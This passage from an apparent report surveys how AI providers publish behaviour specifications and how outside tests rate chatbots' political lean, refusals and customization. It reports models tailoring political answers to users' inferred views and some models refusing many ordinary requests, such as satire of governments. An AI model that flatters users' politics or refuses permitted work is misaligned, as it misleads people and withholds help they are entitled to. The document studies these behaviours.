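Defenders of specifications can therefore argue that mass readership isn't necessary, as long as journalists, researchers, large buyers and lawyers read the documents. Journalists do read them, and Infobae in Spanish and Clubic in French covered the October update within days. But both articles mainly describe what OpenAI wants. Neither helps a reader choose between ChatGPT and Claude, because a reporter would have to read both companies' documents and test both models to compare them.

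Researchers can get a provider's attention, as Xie and colleagues did, but they reported drafting faults. A company can fix a contradiction between two rules without upsetting anyone. A complaint that a rule is unfair to one side of a political dispute would be much harder to settle, and OpenAI's response to the five conflicts doesn't show how it would handle such a complaint.

Large buyers have more leverage. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order lets vendors show they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations, so publishing a specification could now help a seller win a contract. But the government is buying for itself, and its idea of neutrality may differ from the bookkeeper's.

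Deception law could give published specifications some force even if no customer read them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies that mislead consumers about something important to their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove that any particular customer relied on the claim. In 2014, Snapchat settled the commission's charges that it had promised disappearing messages when recipients could easily save them. Snapchat's claim was a plain statement about how its product worked, whereas a specification describes how a company hopes its models will behave, often with a warning that they don't always do so. A promise worded that way is hard to break. A company that claimed to train its models on a specification and didn't would be easier to pursue.

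Lawyers have also used published specifications to support a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. Their lawyers compared successive versions of the Model Spec and alleged that the company had loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The lawyers could make that comparison only because OpenAI had published its rules, and a company that fears such lawsuits may publish vaguer ones.

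## Independent ratings of political lean and refusals

A user who won't read a 26,000-word document might still look at a score from an outside group that gave every assistant the same test. Researchers have built many such tests, mostly of political lean and refusals, but a model's ranking depends a good deal on which test is used.

### Questionnaires

One common way to measure a model's political lean is to give it a survey. In the Political Compass Test, an online quiz, the model rates its agreement with 62 statements. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the answers place the model on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which 25 of 26 models came out as left-wing and libertarian.

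People rarely ask an assistant to choose from a fixed list of answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most researchers who used the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick one of its options. When Röttger and colleagues removed this requirement, the models gave substantively different answers. The answers also changed depending on how the models were forced to choose, how the statements were paraphrased, and whether the models could reply in free text.

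Defenders of questionnaires reply that the tests can still rank models. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites an audit in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in answers and the phrasing explained under 2%. But he doubts that the rankings hold for concrete decisions, and tested this in Switzerland.

He gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which candidates for the Swiss parliament also answer, and compared them with 184 elected members. Each answer counts as 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) or 100 (yes). A model's agreement with a party is

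agreement = 100 × [1 − (average squared difference) / 100²]

so a model that answers "rather yes" wherever the party says "yes" scores 93.75. He then showed nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and had them vote yes or no. He dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro from the comparison because it refused 98% of the time.

On the questionnaire, the other eight models tended to agree most with the left, and were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte. In the referendums they mostly agreed with the center, and were 22 points closer to Die Mitte than to the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it favored in the referendums.

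Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two tests. Part of the shift may also come from offering two answers instead of four. Some models may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 47 of 48 times, which would be unusually often for anyone who had read only the summaries.

Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate. Barmettler reads this as an aversion to change, which a left-right score could easily miss.

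### Writing requests

Many users want help with writing rather than an opinion. *IssueBench* (2025) therefore took 212 political issues and 3,916 writing templates from records of real conversations. It combined every issue with every template in neutral, positive and negative versions, which makes 2,490,576 prompts. A model has an "issue bias" if it consistently expresses the same stance on an issue across these tasks.

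*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 13, 2026. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voter guides, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 templates for texts such as speeches and opinion pieces. Six chatbots answered nearly 25,000 prompts each in July and August. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the answers on a five-level scale from entirely for the proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2) and put refusals in a separate category. The researchers haven't finished checking its ratings against human ones.

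Their example is a proposal for a third legal gender. In response to neutral prompts, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely for it, 1 mostly for it, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against it and 20 entirely against it, and refused three times. Its score is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more favorable than the others to deporting people for minor offenses, imprisoning children and banning burqas in public.

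GPT wrote the most neutral text. Most of its answers were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 9 for Grok. But the scores partly measure how willing a model is to argue for any proposal it is given. The five models that wrote in favor of a third legal gender also wrote, on average, in favor of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). No model wrote mostly against any proposal unless prompted to.

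All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The scale also places every party at +1, +2, −1 or −2, so a perfectly neutral model would appear closest to whichever party held the mildest views.

### What readers think of the answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people read AI models' answers and say whether they favored Democrats or Republicans. More than 10,000 participants saw all 24 models as leaning liberal, according to the summary in Chen's *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025). Chen objects that partisans may call an answer slanted just to send a message.

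In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that an answer can show no slant and still satisfy nobody, as a refusal often does. They want answers that people on both sides approve of.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that the two sides of an issue give an answer. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

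The study used ten Reddit questions, some calm and some angry, on each of 20 American controversies. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each view a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about tradeoffs. Each of the 7,434 participants rated four answers on different issues without knowing which model had written them.

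| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok and the balanced GPT answer have the same gap, 0.01, but both sides liked the balanced answer better. On the gap alone, they would be rated equally neutral. Grok's small overall gap also hides differences by topic. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

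The balanced instruction raised GPT's approval among conservatives by 0.08 and lowered it among liberals by 0.03. On average, approval was less than 0.10 lower for a balanced answer than for one that took the participant's own side, but among conservatives on abortion it was 0.26 lower. Some participants objected to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

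### Counting refusals

SpeechMap, a volunteer project funded by donations, asks models to write contentious speech. An AI judge labels each response as complete, evasive or a denial, and the score is the share of complete responses. SpeechMap's latest published update covers 569,000 responses from 269 models, about 2,100 per model. It also gives companies an index, which is a weighted average of their recent models' scores in which the newest count most.

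In that update, Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't, so a user could make a permissive assistant fairly strict by changing a speed setting. Mistral overtook xAI at the top of the company ranking, and Anthropic came 20th.

SpeechMap also replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with a cheaper model from xAI. Average scores barely changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 34.9% to 29.0% on the same responses. Someone comparing the old and new rankings could easily mistake the drop for a tightening of Anthropic's rules.

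The same Claude model refused only 0.9% of the Swedish writing requests. Both figures can be right, because voter-guide proposals seldom give a model much reason to refuse, while SpeechMap deliberately tests requests that do. A buyer would need to know which kind of request is more like her own.

Refusals can also depend on whom the user wants to criticize. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested AI models with requests for material such as protest flyers and poems satirizing or criticizing governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but not against the king of Thailand, the Associated Press reported in PBS's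 *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

In one refusal quoted by the Oversight Board, Claude Opus 4 mentioned the risk to individuals who used the material. That is a serious concern for a protester in Bangkok, but the Board sent its requests from Australia, where no such law applied. The Board found no difference between the two groups of countries when it asked the models for an opinion, so a test made up only of opinion questions would have missed the problem.

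Models can also fail a request without refusing it. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, reports that when Princeton researchers asked for social media posts against a viewpoint, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time.

### When the answer depends on the user

These tests all treat a model as the same for every user. Timoneda, who found the change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, also tested whether users with different politics get the same answers. In each conversation, a scripted user makes small talk about a topic and gradually reveals a view. The user then asks a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and presses twice for a direct answer. The abortion scripts differ only in the user's politics, which range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Timoneda ran each combination of model, topic and user 50 times in the summer of 2026.

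GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that laid out both sides without choosing counted as taking no position. Both judges were also among the six models tested, but the main results held with either judge alone.

| Model | Abortion answers that took no position | Average positions across user groups |
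|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | few positions outside one group |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

GPT adapted its answers to its users' politics. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Gemma, an open model from Google, never took a side. Grok usually declined, but when it did answer, it adapted only to conservatives and gave liberals roughly centrist answers. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those positions were conservative and some liberal, so the clear asymmetry is in how often Claude took a position with each group.

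A single score would hide most of these differences. If an auditor counts every refusal as a 5, a model averages 5 whether it refuses everyone, gives everyone a middling answer, or answers 9 to liberals and 1 to conservatives.

The pattern also changed with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude declined to answer almost all users, whatever their views, while DeepSeek, which mostly declined on abortion, usually answered and took the user's side. On climate change, four models kept to the scientific consensus whatever the user thought. On a scale where 10 is the consensus, Grok averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong skeptics. All six models condemned Nazism, even to a sympathetic user, and all six took the user's side on pineapple pizza. Timoneda concludes that the models' restraint on politics is a policy, since they can adapt to the user.

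Timoneda reached the commercial models through their APIs, so they may have lacked instructions that the consumer apps add. Google's main assistant is Gemini, not Gemma, so Gemini users learn little from the Gemma result. Timoneda defines a refusal more broadly than most people would. A user who wanted both sides of the abortion debate might be happy with an answer that Timoneda counts as a refusal.

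### One model under several tests

The four main tests give quite different pictures of GPT and Grok.

| Test | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| American approval ratings (Stray and colleagues) | Most liberal lean of five models | Almost no gap between the sides |
| Swedish writing requests (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Most neutral text of six models | More conservative on migration, crime and gender |
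| Conversations about abortion (Timoneda) | Took positions with nearly everyone, mostly liberal | Mostly declined, otherwise conservative |
| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Voted with the majority 47 times out of 48 | Voted no 45 times out of 48 |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different model versions. But Stray and colleagues and Barmettler both tested GPT-5.4, which leaned most liberal in one test and followed Swiss majorities in the other. Grok 4.3 leaned conservative on social questions in both the Swedish and the abortion tests. So a rating can hold across methods, particularly for a model that differs sharply from its competitors. Rankings of models that are close together are less reliable.

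### What neutrality would be

The tests also disagree because they assume different ideals. A compass test makes it easy to treat its center as neutral, though Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has given a good argument for this. They reject the average of public opinion as a definition of neutral for the same reason. Other researchers score an answer by how many views from public debate it includes, but Stray and colleagues object that adding one group's view may lose another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. Bruinsma and colleagues cite work arguing that removing all political judgment from a model is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable.

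Balanced approval may require an answer to be vague about the facts if one side of a dispute believes something false. Stray and colleagues avoid this by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is warming. They suspect that their standard would also encourage accuracy on factual questions, but they haven't tested this.

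Their definition also applies to a single answer that everyone reads. A model that guessed each user's politics and wrote for that side could get about 0.74 from conservatives and 0.75 from liberals, more than the balanced answer gets from either. A company that measured approval among its own users might therefore reward the accommodation Timoneda found in GPT. A neutral policy would presumably have to treat users alike as well as please them.

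### Tests by companies, rules by governments

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias that grades a model's answers to about 500 prompts written with five different slants. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses paired prompts to have a model support opposing positions and checks whether it treats both equally well. Anthropic published scores for competitors' models as well as its own. Meta also published an evaluation in 2025, and OpenAI published another in 2026.

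Timoneda notes that the 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tests vary the slant of the question but not what the model knows about the user, and that they stop after one reply. A model could do well on both tests and still answer strongly conservative users more often than it answers anyone else. Stray and colleagues criticize the companies for measuring only American liberal or conservative slant, not having people rate the answers, and not defining "bias" or "balance" rigorously.

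A company that tests its own models chooses the questions, the grader and what to publish. Even an honest company may favor a definition of neutrality that its models already meet. Outside raters have interests too. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which tested Meta's models and its competitors', and a Google program helped pay for the research by Stray and colleagues. But outsiders who release their prompts and answers, as SpeechMap does, let others check for favoritism.

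Trump's order on buying neutral models has given companies more reason to test for political bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the government would require vendors to measure political bias in models they sell to it. This also gives companies a reason to pick tests they will pass. According to Stray and colleagues, companies already tune their models against various neutrality tests.

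In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and thinks the Oversight Board found a more real problem. The statement would help little with the questions where ratings disagree most, such as whether abortion should be legal, because those aren't purely factual.

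### Ratings as consumer information

Ratings go out of date quickly. Stray and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, but the bookkeeper's ChatGPT Plus plan now comes with GPT-6 Sol. The Swedish paper is dated September 29, sixteen days after the election. SpeechMap stays more current because it tests new models as they appear, but it has to raise the money for this from donors.

No one seems to have tested whether published ratings change which assistant people choose. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. Nearly 300 Americans chose between two fact-checking chatbots after seeing examples of the news outlets each would use, such as The Guardian for one and Fox News for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the chatbot with left-leaning sources, as did three-quarters of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the one with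 right-leaning sources.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and were free, so participants had no obvious difference in capability or price to weigh against the politics. This is good evidence that many people will choose by political lean when they can see it and it requires no trade-off, but it doesn't show that they would give up a better spreadsheet tool for it. Some participants may also have chosen outlets they knew or trusted to be accurate, whatever the outlets' politics.

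Bias warnings can affect trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to talk all the participants out of their belief over three rounds.

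Without a warning, agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who fully reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. People who had seen the warning wrote and argued more, and were somewhat less willing to use AI this way again.

Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same chatbot, and the warnings made both groups more likely to see it as biased against them. They then learned less from it, although it presented the consensus among economists. In the lemons experiment, accuracy labels helped people pick better systems, but an unreliable label about politics could lead them to reject good advice.

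A rating can also influence a developer even if no users read it. When xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored about 78% on SpeechMap, well below the company's usual 90% or more, someone at xAI asked for a new test. The company had changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals, and the scores rose to 94% with reasoning and 98% without. SpeechMap's organizers called this their first major success. However, the project counts every completed request as an improvement, and the parent of a depressed teenager might disagree.

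## Customizing an assistant's values without changing provider

Users can write standing instructions for a model, as xAI did to make Grok 4 Fast refuse less, though users' instructions carry less authority than the provider's. If the bookkeeper could use such instructions to get GPT-6 Sol's skills with an approach to abortion that suits her, she would no longer have to accept the provider's whole bundle.

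### What users can set

ChatGPT has several settings that carry over between chats. One is *custom instructions*, where users describe themselves and how they want the assistant to respond. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using them for tone, level of detail and areas of focus. Users write the text themselves, so the bookkeeper could also ask for the strongest objection to any plan she describes.

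ChatGPT users who don't want to write anything can pick a personality from a menu: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. Since December 2025 they have also been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, and for more or fewer headings and lists (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*).

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) explains that ChatGPT's memory combines details users have given with insights that ChatGPT itself draws from past chats. Memory is on by default, but users can turn it off. They can also ask what ChatGPT remembers and delete it, but OpenAI's help pages didn't explain how ChatGPT chooses what to remember from past chats.

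ChatGPT's personality and memory settings can conflict. OpenAI warns that if someone picks the Quirky personality but ChatGPT remembers that she likes serious answers, the memory may weaken or override the personality.

### Tone and values

According to OpenAI, a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates, but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. ChatGPT with the Friendly personality should therefore refuse the same requests as before, but more kindly. The personality also doesn't set the tone of everything ChatGPT writes. If a user picks Friendly and asks for a letter to a client, the letter's tone should suit the client rather than match the setting.

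That is a company's description of its own product, and settings that seem unrelated to refusals can still affect them. On SpeechMap, for example, Grok 4.20 completed far fewer contentious requests when it didn't reason first. A researcher could test the personalities by sending the same contentious requests under each one and counting the refusals.

Some of the personalities also seem to change more than tone. OpenAI describes Candid as pointing out risks and gaps in a plan, and Efficient as answering directly and briefly. Someone who wants to put her retirement savings into a friend's restaurant might get a clear warning from Candid and a finished letter to the bank from Efficient. In OpenAI's sample answers to a person worrying about an unanswered message, Default reassures them that such worry is normal, while Efficient tells them they are assuming too much. How readily an assistant contradicts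 its user is one of its values, so a user who picks Candid to escape flattery may be changing a value slightly, or she may just get the same flattery in blunter words.

### Who can change which rules

Some rules cannot be changed through any setting. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec assigns every rule one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Instructions from a higher level override those from a lower level.

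| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | No messages designed to manipulate the politics of particular people or groups |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica outside contexts such as art or science |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | A company's instruction that its bot should argue against affirmative action |
| User | The user or the business, by asking explicitly | Present both sides of a moral question |
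| Guideline | The user or the business, even by implication | No swearing, until someone asks for a realistic pirate |

Suppose the bookkeeper opposes a new local tax on small businesses. If she asks ChatGPT whether the tax is a good idea, it should by default give her both sides. But if she asks for a one-sided letter to the newspaper, it should write one, because balance is a user-level default that she can override with an explicit request. OpenAI says it wants an explicit request before a model gives up objectivity or truthfulness, so that these don't "quietly drift based on vibes." A few complaints about taxes in earlier chats shouldn't be enough to make ChatGPT's answers one-sided.

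Now suppose she makes the same request to an assistant inside her accounting software, which runs on OpenAI's model. If the software company has told the assistant to stay out of politics, its instruction outranks hers and she won't get the letter. The company could also have told the assistant to take a side, and OpenAI acknowledges that users might not know this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has its bot deflect when a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4.

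OpenAI gives businesses this freedom partly because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market." But the bookkeeper chose the software for its invoices and tax forms, and the assistant came with it. Bundling therefore weakens the market pressure OpenAI relies on.

Finally, suppose she wants a letter that plays on her neighbor's money worries to turn him against the mayor. Such a letter breaks a root rule, so neither she nor the software company can get it by changing an instruction. The rule applies even when users ask the model to persuade them. In another of OpenAI's examples, a father of two describes himself and asks ChatGPT to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The model should offer general arguments for the opponent but not tailor them to him, since anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate.

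OpenAI also pledged that customization and personalization in ChatGPT would never override any rule above the guideline level. Taken literally, this would stop the bookkeeper from using custom instructions to get one-sided answers, because the rule requiring balance is one level above guidelines. OpenAI presumably meant to restrict how it and outside developers change users' answers, since it elsewhere allows users to customize the viewpoint.

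A user's setting can change what an assistant does only where the provider permits it, as with adult content. In October 2025, OpenAI was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica in ChatGPT. Users can't lift the restriction on erotica with their own instructions because it is set at the system level. An adult setting would work only because OpenAI had changed the rule for accounts it accepts as belonging to adults.

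### How far instructions move a model

The Swedish election study by Bruinsma and colleagues gives good evidence that models will argue either side on request. Besides the neutral prompts, the researchers asked each model to explain why a proposal was a good idea, and then why it was a bad one. When they asked for support, 83% to 93% of a model's texts, on average, were mostly or entirely in favor. When they asked for opposition, 97% to 99% were mostly or entirely against.

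Even GPT, which wrote the most neutral text when not asked to take a side, wrote in favor 83% of the time when asked to, and against 98% of the time when asked to do that. Every model took the requested side in at least half of its texts on at least 104 of the 107 proposals. For a single piece of writing, adding a few words to the request probably matters more than choosing a different provider.

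The models may have followed requests for criticism more reliably because they tend to add objections to praise more often than they add praise to criticism. The study didn't test this.

A model can write a one-sided text on request without any change in its values. A standing instruction is meant to affect answers to questions the user hasn't thought of yet, and those are harder to control. Even xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in July 2025 moved some answers to the right and others to the left. Caoui doubts that users' instructions can change a model's deeper traits as easily as its manner.

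The Swedish study also doesn't show how long an instruction keeps working, because the researchers sent each request separately. OpenAI's rules suggest two ways an instruction can stop working within a chat. A later instruction from the user replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. In a very long chat, ChatGPT may also drop part of the history, including the instruction, without the user realizing. Custom instructions avoid the second problem because ChatGPT applies them to every conversation, but the model may not follow them as closely in the fiftieth message as in the first.

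It is also unclear whether customization makes a model less capable. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded which side a text took but didn't measure its quality. Bhatia and colleagues changed small models' stances without lowering their test scores, but they did it by retraining the models. The bookkeeper could check whether her own instructions make ChatGPT less capable by giving it the same ten spreadsheet problems with and without the instructions.

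### When the assistant infers a user's politics

Custom instructions and memory can also change answers in ways the user didn't request. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, without mentioning a party. They entered each set of opinions as custom instructions in one version and had ChatGPT store it in memory in another. They asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat, and compared the answers with those from an account where they had revealed nothing.

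Two ChatGPT users, one with Republican custom instructions and one with Democratic ones, asked for three ways to improve America. ChatGPT recommended finishing border barriers "where needed" and setting term limits for Congress to the first user, and automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy to the second. When they asked how to improve the world, it again recommended border security to the first user, along with church programs, and action on climate change to the second.

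None of the four opinions was about immigration. ChatGPT apparently inferred a whole political outlook from them and answered accordingly. This creates another kind of bundling problem, because someone who opposes abortion but wants more immigration would get advice based on opinions she doesn't hold.

ChatGPT described the effects of climate change in much the same way to everyone, and the news stories it picked had no clear connection to the user's politics. It told everyone that voter registration was necessary, but its answers to Republican users left out the problems with the current system that its other answers mentioned.

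The researchers also measured how many words the answers shared:

similarity = distinct words in both answers / distinct words in either answer

On average, answers for Democratic users were closer to the neutral account's answers (0.31 with memory and 0.32 with custom instructions) than answers for Republican users were (0.25 and 0.26). Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default.

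The word counts are weak evidence, however. The two sets of Republican answers had a similarity of only 0.23, slightly less than either had with the Democratic answers. If the user's politics had strongly shaped the wording, the two Republican sets should have been more alike. Some Republican answers also came in short paragraphs while others had headings and bullet points, which may have lowered the overlap for reasons unrelated to politics. The content of the recommendations is more convincing, but the researchers mostly collected one answer per question for each version, so chance could explain some of the differences.

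The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. But Timoneda found similar behavior in newer models, including GPT-5.5, when users revealed their politics during a conversation. That makes the effect more likely to be real, though it doesn't show that today's memory feature works as it did in 2025.

ChatGPT was also slower to store some of the Republican opinions. It stored support for DEI programs after one message, but hadn't stored opposition to them after 20 messages or concern about vaccination after ten. It argued against both of these views and stored them only when the researchers told it to. The researchers used one account for each side, so the difference could be due to chance. If it happens regularly, memory would personalize answers more for some users than for others.

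Under OpenAI's rules, a model may use a user's history to change guideline-level defaults such as tone, but it should change its balance only when the user explicitly asks. ChatGPT's advice on border barriers seems to break that rule, although OpenAI published this version of the rule after releasing the model. A user who asks for a conservative argument knows she is reading one, but if the model makes the same argument because of what it remembers about her, she may assume everyone gets that answer.

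### How many people change anything

These settings matter little if few people use them. OpenAI explains on its help page how to change ChatGPT's personality but doesn't say there how many users have done so. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite research on other online services that found people commonly either choose their privacy settings when they join or keep the defaults. They also cite evidence that users don't understand how ChatGPT's memory works. People may be more willing to change an irritating tone than a privacy setting, since they encounter the tone every day.

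OpenAI's release notes list five updates to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January 22 and May 28, 2026. Anyone who never opens the settings menu gets these changes automatically. The updates suggest that many people use the default tone, since OpenAI would have less reason to keep revising it if most users had set their own.

Keeping the default is therefore weak evidence of what a user wants. She may like it, may not know that she can change it, or may have decided that changing it isn't worth the trouble.

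### Does customization undo the bundle?

Customization can help some users. In the earlier example of two markets, model A was more capable, but most users preferred model B's values, which were worth $10 a month to them. If a setting let these users give A those values, they would get both the more capable model and the $10 monthly benefit.

But users' choice of provider would then reveal less about their values. Before customization, B attracted 37.8% of the users who preferred its values and 18.2% of the others. If everyone could set either model to the values they preferred, B would attract 26.9% of each group, and its sales would reveal nothing about users' values. If only one user in ten customized, however, the gap between the groups would shrink only from about 20 percentage points to 18.

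Users' settings could give the provider better information about what they want than its sales do. A user who turns on an option gives up no capability and pays no more, so her choice is good evidence that she wants what she thinks the option does. But OpenAI's menus mostly offer choices of style, so OpenAI mostly learns which styles users prefer. Outsiders also can't see the settings, though they can estimate market shares.

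The provider also decides how much users can change. Nearly half of the rules that Xie and colleagues counted in the August 2026 Model Spec were root rules, which users cannot change. Many of these rules protect other people, such as the neighbor with money worries, and it would be odd to let the bookkeeper turn those rules off. Still, a user who objects to a root rule has to find another provider, just as she would if there were no settings.

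Karadal and Keküllüoğlu worry mainly that personalized answers will reinforce what people already believe. They cite research in which people's views became stronger after they used AI search, even without personalization. Their own experiment measured only ChatGPT's answers, so it can't show whether those answers reinforced anyone's beliefs. There is also a reasonable case for letting people choose a slant, since adults choose partisan newspapers and OpenAI says its assistant's role is to assist humanity, "not to shape it." That case is much weaker when users didn't choose the slant and don't know about it.

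The researchers recommend that providers leave memory off until users turn it on, and that they stop personalizing answers to requests for information. The second proposal would remove some useful help, because an assistant with the bookkeeper's profession in memory can skip the basics when explaining a tax rule. A provider could instead let the assistant use facts about her work by default, and her political opinions only if she asks.

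## Episodes in which values moved users between providers

In the last days of February 2026, many people who objected to OpenAI making a sale to the military deleted the ChatGPT app, and some of them installed Claude. ChatGPT has no setting that changes what OpenAI sells to the military. The episode is probably the best-documented case of users changing AI providers over a principle, although the principle concerned the companies' conduct more than what their models wrote.

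### The Pentagon contracts

Anthropic was already working for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the department now insisted on "any lawful use" and had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it kept the two exceptions. He refused to drop them.

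He argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought that today's models were too unreliable for these weapons, but that the weapons might one day be critical to national defense.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agreement was worth up to $200 million.

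OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argued that its protections were stronger because its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and its limit on surveillance covered only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Critics thought this wording still allowed a lot of surveillance.

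The companies therefore differed less than the protest suggested. A user who left ChatGPT for Claude because she opposed all military use of AI moved to a company that says it was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. OpenAI's contract also did not change how ChatGPT answered ordinary users.

The boycott also began before the contract. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists started QuitGPT after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political committee supporting Trump. About 17,000 people had signed pledges by then. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that after the Pentagon deal, people on social media still cited the donations as part of their reason for leaving, so they were not objecting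 to the deal alone.

### What the 295% measures

The most widely quoted figure from the boycott is a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls, published by Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, calculated it by comparing US uninstalls on Saturday, February 28, with those on the day before. Digiday repeated the figure without mentioning the one-day comparison, so its readers could easily have taken it for a lasting rise.

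A single day is a poor baseline. Lee puts the average daily change in uninstalls over the previous 30 days at 9%. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day, they would have risen thirteenfold in a month, so they must have risen and fallen sharply from day to day. (A 50% rise from 100 to 150 and a 33% fall back to 100 average out to a gain of about 8%.) A better figure, also from Lee, is that uninstalls over the four days from February 28 to March 3 averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

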